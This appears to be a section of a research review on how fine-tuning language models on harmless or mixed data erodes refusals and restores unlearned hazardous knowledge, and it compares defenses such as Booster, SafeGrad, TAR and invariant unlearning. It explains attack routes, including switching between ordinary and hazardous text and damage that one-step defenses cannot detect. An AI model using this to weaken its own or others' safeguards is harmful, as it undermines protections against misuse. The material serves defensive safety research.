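Fine-tuning on harmless data can greatly weaken a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused almost every harmful request and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples, for instance from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers. The attack success rate rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. That was the worst result across several models and datasets. Guo and colleagues also did the safety training for their main analysis themselves, so companies' models may be more resistant. In *TamperBench*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks.

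Earlier researchers had blamed weakened refusals on a few unusual examples whose gradients conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues compared high-conflict, low-conflict and random examples, and all three sets weakened refusals to a similar degree. A provider therefore can't prevent the damage just by removing the examples that conflict most.

The models still seemed to recognize harmful requests. Guo and colleagues estimated how strongly the model favored words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer after each layer. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal words still became more likely in the middle and late layers, but the compliant words did so earlier and ended up ahead. Adding a fixed refusal-style opening reduced the attack success rate by 50% without further training.

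A defender who monitors the harmful loss could easily miss a change of this kind. Suppose a harmful answer is 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and fine-tuning raises the probability of its first token from 1% to 50%. The model may then comply about half the time, but the average loss over the answer falls by only ln(50)/200, or about 0.02.

### Why movie reviews did little damage

Huang and colleagues saw no such effect when they fine-tuned only on SST2, a set of sentences from movie reviews. The harmful loss rose slightly, and after 2,000 steps the harmful score was 1.3% with plain safety training and 1.9% with Booster. Since there was no damage to prevent, the test can't show whether Booster protects a model fine-tuned on harmless data.

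Both findings can be true because the datasets train the model to do different things. Nearly every example in a general instruction dataset trains it to start a helpful reply to an open-ended request, whereas SST2 trains it only to give a sentiment label. This difference might also partly explain why Booster's advantage almost disappeared when the customer's data came from AlpacaEval.

The strength of the original refusals may matter too. With harmless SST2 data, the model with plain safety training reached only 81.5% accuracy on the sentiment task, compared with 92.9% for Booster. Huang and colleagues suspect that the plainly trained model had also learned to refuse harmless questions. Such a model can lose some of its tendency to refuse before it starts answering harmful requests. The two groups also used different models and training settings, so the type of data is a likely but unproven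 explanation.

Gradient measurements fit the SST2 result. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine between the gradients of the customer's loss and the alignment loss. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The default customer task was again SST2, this time with Gemma-3-4B-IT.

| Harmful share of the customer's data | Cosine |
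|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 |
| 25% | −0.05 |
| 50% | −0.09 |
| 75% | −0.13 |
| 100% | −0.16 |

A small gradient step of length ℓ on the customer's data changes the alignment loss by about −ℓ‖∇f‖ times the cosine between the gradients of the alignment loss and the loss on the customer's data. A step on harmless data therefore lowers the alignment loss very slightly, while a step on harmful data raises it.

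### Damage that starts after the first step

According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), fine-tuning can start out perpendicular to the directions that matter for refusals and still turn toward them, because the loss on the harmless task is curved. A cosine near zero at the first step therefore doesn't guarantee that later steps will be harmless.

A simplified calculation shows how. Let u be the loss on the harmless data and H its matrix of second derivatives. Let a be a direction of length 1 along which refusals are fragile, and suppose that ∇u has no component along a at the released weights. The first step of gradient descent then doesn't move the weights along a at all. However, it changes the gradient by about −ηH∇u, so the second step moves them along a by η²c, where c = aᵀH∇u. The third step moves them by about twice as much, and so on. After T steps the total is about

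η²cT(T − 1)/2

If the alignment loss is at a minimum with curvature s along a, it rises by s/2 times the square of this distance. For large T that is about

sη⁴c²T⁴/8

This matches the main result in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, that alignment loss grows with the fourth power of training time. Doubling the training time makes the damage 16 times as large. But the damage after one step is zero, so a defender who simulated one step would see none, even if they had guessed the harmless dataset correctly.

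The fourth-power law holds only if the first gradient is exactly perpendicular to a. If the gradient has even a small component along a, the damage starts with the first step and at first grows with the square of the number of steps. The law also can't hold for long, since the quadratic approximations fail once the weights have moved far enough.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes the effect as invisible to all existing defenses, which is an overstatement. SafeGrad recomputes the customer's gradient and the alignment gradient at every fine-tuning step and removes the part of the first that opposes the second, so it can respond to a conflict that develops after fine-tuning begins. However, only a provider who runs the fine-tuning can use it.

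Guo and colleagues provide some evidence that flatness at the released weights isn't enough to protect refusals. For each of 100 refusals, they computed the gradient gᵢ of its log probability, then took the largest eigenvalue of the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ. This eigenvalue measures how sensitive the refusals are to small weight changes in the most sensitive direction. Safety training reduced this sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers, yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to break the refusals. By then the sensitivity for one weight matrix in the last layer had risen by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions.

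The initial flatness is partly automatic, because gradients shrink when the probability of refusal is near 1. Refusals becoming less likely could likewise explain part of the later rise, but not all of it, because the middle layers became even less sensitive while the last layers became more sensitive.

Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA and ASAM, a variant of SAM, during the harmless fine-tuning. Both reduced the early damage, but they protected less as the amount of data grew.

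### TAR against ordinary and mixed data

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also be one stage of a harmful attack. Attackers who switched between ordinary and hazardous text defeated TAR until Tamirisa and colleagues simulated such a switch in training. This change lowered the model's biosecurity accuracy after these attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%.

The paper's simulated attack starts with ordinary text and switches to hazardous text, on average two thirds of the way through its 64 steps. The paper labels the real attacks as following the same order, but elsewhere describes them as 200 hazardous steps followed by 300 ordinary ones. If the second description is correct, the simulated attack helped even though the real ones ran in the opposite order.

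If an attacker first fine-tunes on ordinary text, the weights change before the attacker computes any gradient on hazardous data. A one-step defense may never have tested those new weights.

Fine-tuning on harmless data alone did little to weaken TAR's protection. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on economics texts for two epochs, which raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%. Its accuracy on biosecurity questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. In a version of TAR that protects against chemical weapons knowledge, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 28.4% to 27.5%. The fine-tuning was mild, with a learning rate of only 0.000002.

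### Deleted knowledge and unrelated tasks

Unlearned models can recover hazardous knowledge when fine-tuned on unrelated data. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a model that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations on hazardous texts toward random vectors. They fine-tuned it on six unrelated tasks, including math problems, news topics and movie reviews, until its accuracy on each task leveled off. Its accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose from 32% to an average of 58%, close to the 63% it scored before unlearning.

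In a separate test, a model had unlearned a set of news articles with negative preference optimization (NPO). Fine-tuning it on commonsense puzzles raised its score for reproducing the articles word for word from 2.5 to 57.3, close to the 58.4 it scored before unlearning.

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues propose invariant unlearning (ILU), which adds a penalty computed on a harmless dataset. Let u(m, w) be the loss on that dataset when the model's outputs are multiplied by a number m. The training objective is

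ℓ_f(w) + γℓ_r(w) + λ(∂u/∂m at m = 1)²

where ℓ_f and ℓ_r are again the forget and retain losses, and γ and λ are weights. The penalty is zero when a slight rescaling of the outputs would not change the loss on the harmless data. The idea is that harmless fine-tuning should then have less reason to change the model. The penalty is a local condition, like Booster's, but it doesn't simulate any attack.

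The next table gives accuracy on the hazardous biology questions, so lower is better. The last column averages over the six unrelated tasks and three points during each run. ILU uses math problems as its harmless dataset.

| Unlearning method | Before fine-tuning (%) | After 60 hazardous examples (%) | With unrelated data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32 | 64 | 58 |
| RMU with SAM | 34 | 40 | – |
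| RMU with ILU | 32 | 46 | 35 |
| NPO | 48 | 63 | 53 |
| NPO with SAM | 44 | 46 | – |
| NPO with ILU | 44 | 50 | 44 |

ILU kept most of the knowledge from returning, and it worked on tasks other than math. For NPO, ILU may have worked because it stopped the later fine-tuning from partly reversing the weight change that unlearning had made. The cosine between the two changes was −0.41 without ILU. With ILU it was 0.09, so they were almost perpendicular.

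SAM did better than ILU against hazardous examples in this test, but its advantage may not be reliable. Fan and colleagues also attacked an RMU model trained with SAM, using the same base model and 60 hazardous examples for one epoch. Accuracy rose from 34% to 60%, compared with 40% in this test. By the 60% result, SAM would be worse than ILU even against the attack it was designed for.

SAM helped against unrelated data in a short test. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned models for one epoch on 60 examples of news, math problems or movie reviews. In all three cases, the model with SAM recovered less hazardous knowledge than the one without it. This is encouraging because SAM's perturbation used only the hazardous texts. But the attack was very short compared with training until the model has learned the new task.

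Wang and colleagues also compared ILU with TAR and latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains against harmful changes to the activations. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the same six unrelated tasks.

| Method | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy with unrelated data (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 27 | 39 | 0.3 |
| NPO with LAT | 28 | 36 | 0.4 |
| TAR | 28 | 30 | 124 |
| NPO with ILU | 27 | 30 | 2 |

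TAR again lost only about two points, even though this test was harder than the economics one. ILU did as well without simulating any fine-tuning steps, so a purely local condition can predict how a long training run turns out when the data is unrelated to the deleted knowledge.

### A broad perturbation or an exact step

In principle, a worst-case perturbation should protect against fine-tuning on harmless data better than Booster's step does. Measurements in *SafeGrad* show that the two point in different directions. With entirely harmful data, the cosine of −0.16 means a step down the harmful loss is about 81 degrees away from the step that raises the alignment loss fastest, so training against one may do little to protect against the other.

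But the first step on harmless data was also almost perpendicular to the worst-case direction, with a cosine of 0.02. A worst-case perturbation would still cover harmless training if its single step found the true worst point within its radius and the training stayed within that radius, but neither is guaranteed. The small improvement from LAT suggests that perturbing activations doesn't give broad protection in practice, although LAT differs from Vaccine.

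The results of Wang and colleagues support using harmless data in the defense when the attacker's data is harmless, though Booster's step remains the closer match for an attacker whose harmful answers resemble the defender's. ILU's penalty protected less against unrelated fine-tuning when they computed it on the hazardous texts than on math problems. Using three harmless datasets was no better than using one. Tamirisa and colleagues similarly used harmless data in the chemical and cybersecurity versions of TAR, where some simulated attackers train only on ordinary text.

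It is less clear that this would protect refusals. General instructions directly teach a model to comply, whereas math problems don't teach it the biology it has unlearned, at least not directly. Wang and colleagues leave the extension to safety training for future work. Making the model resist what general instructions teach might also make it harder to fine-tune for ordinary use.
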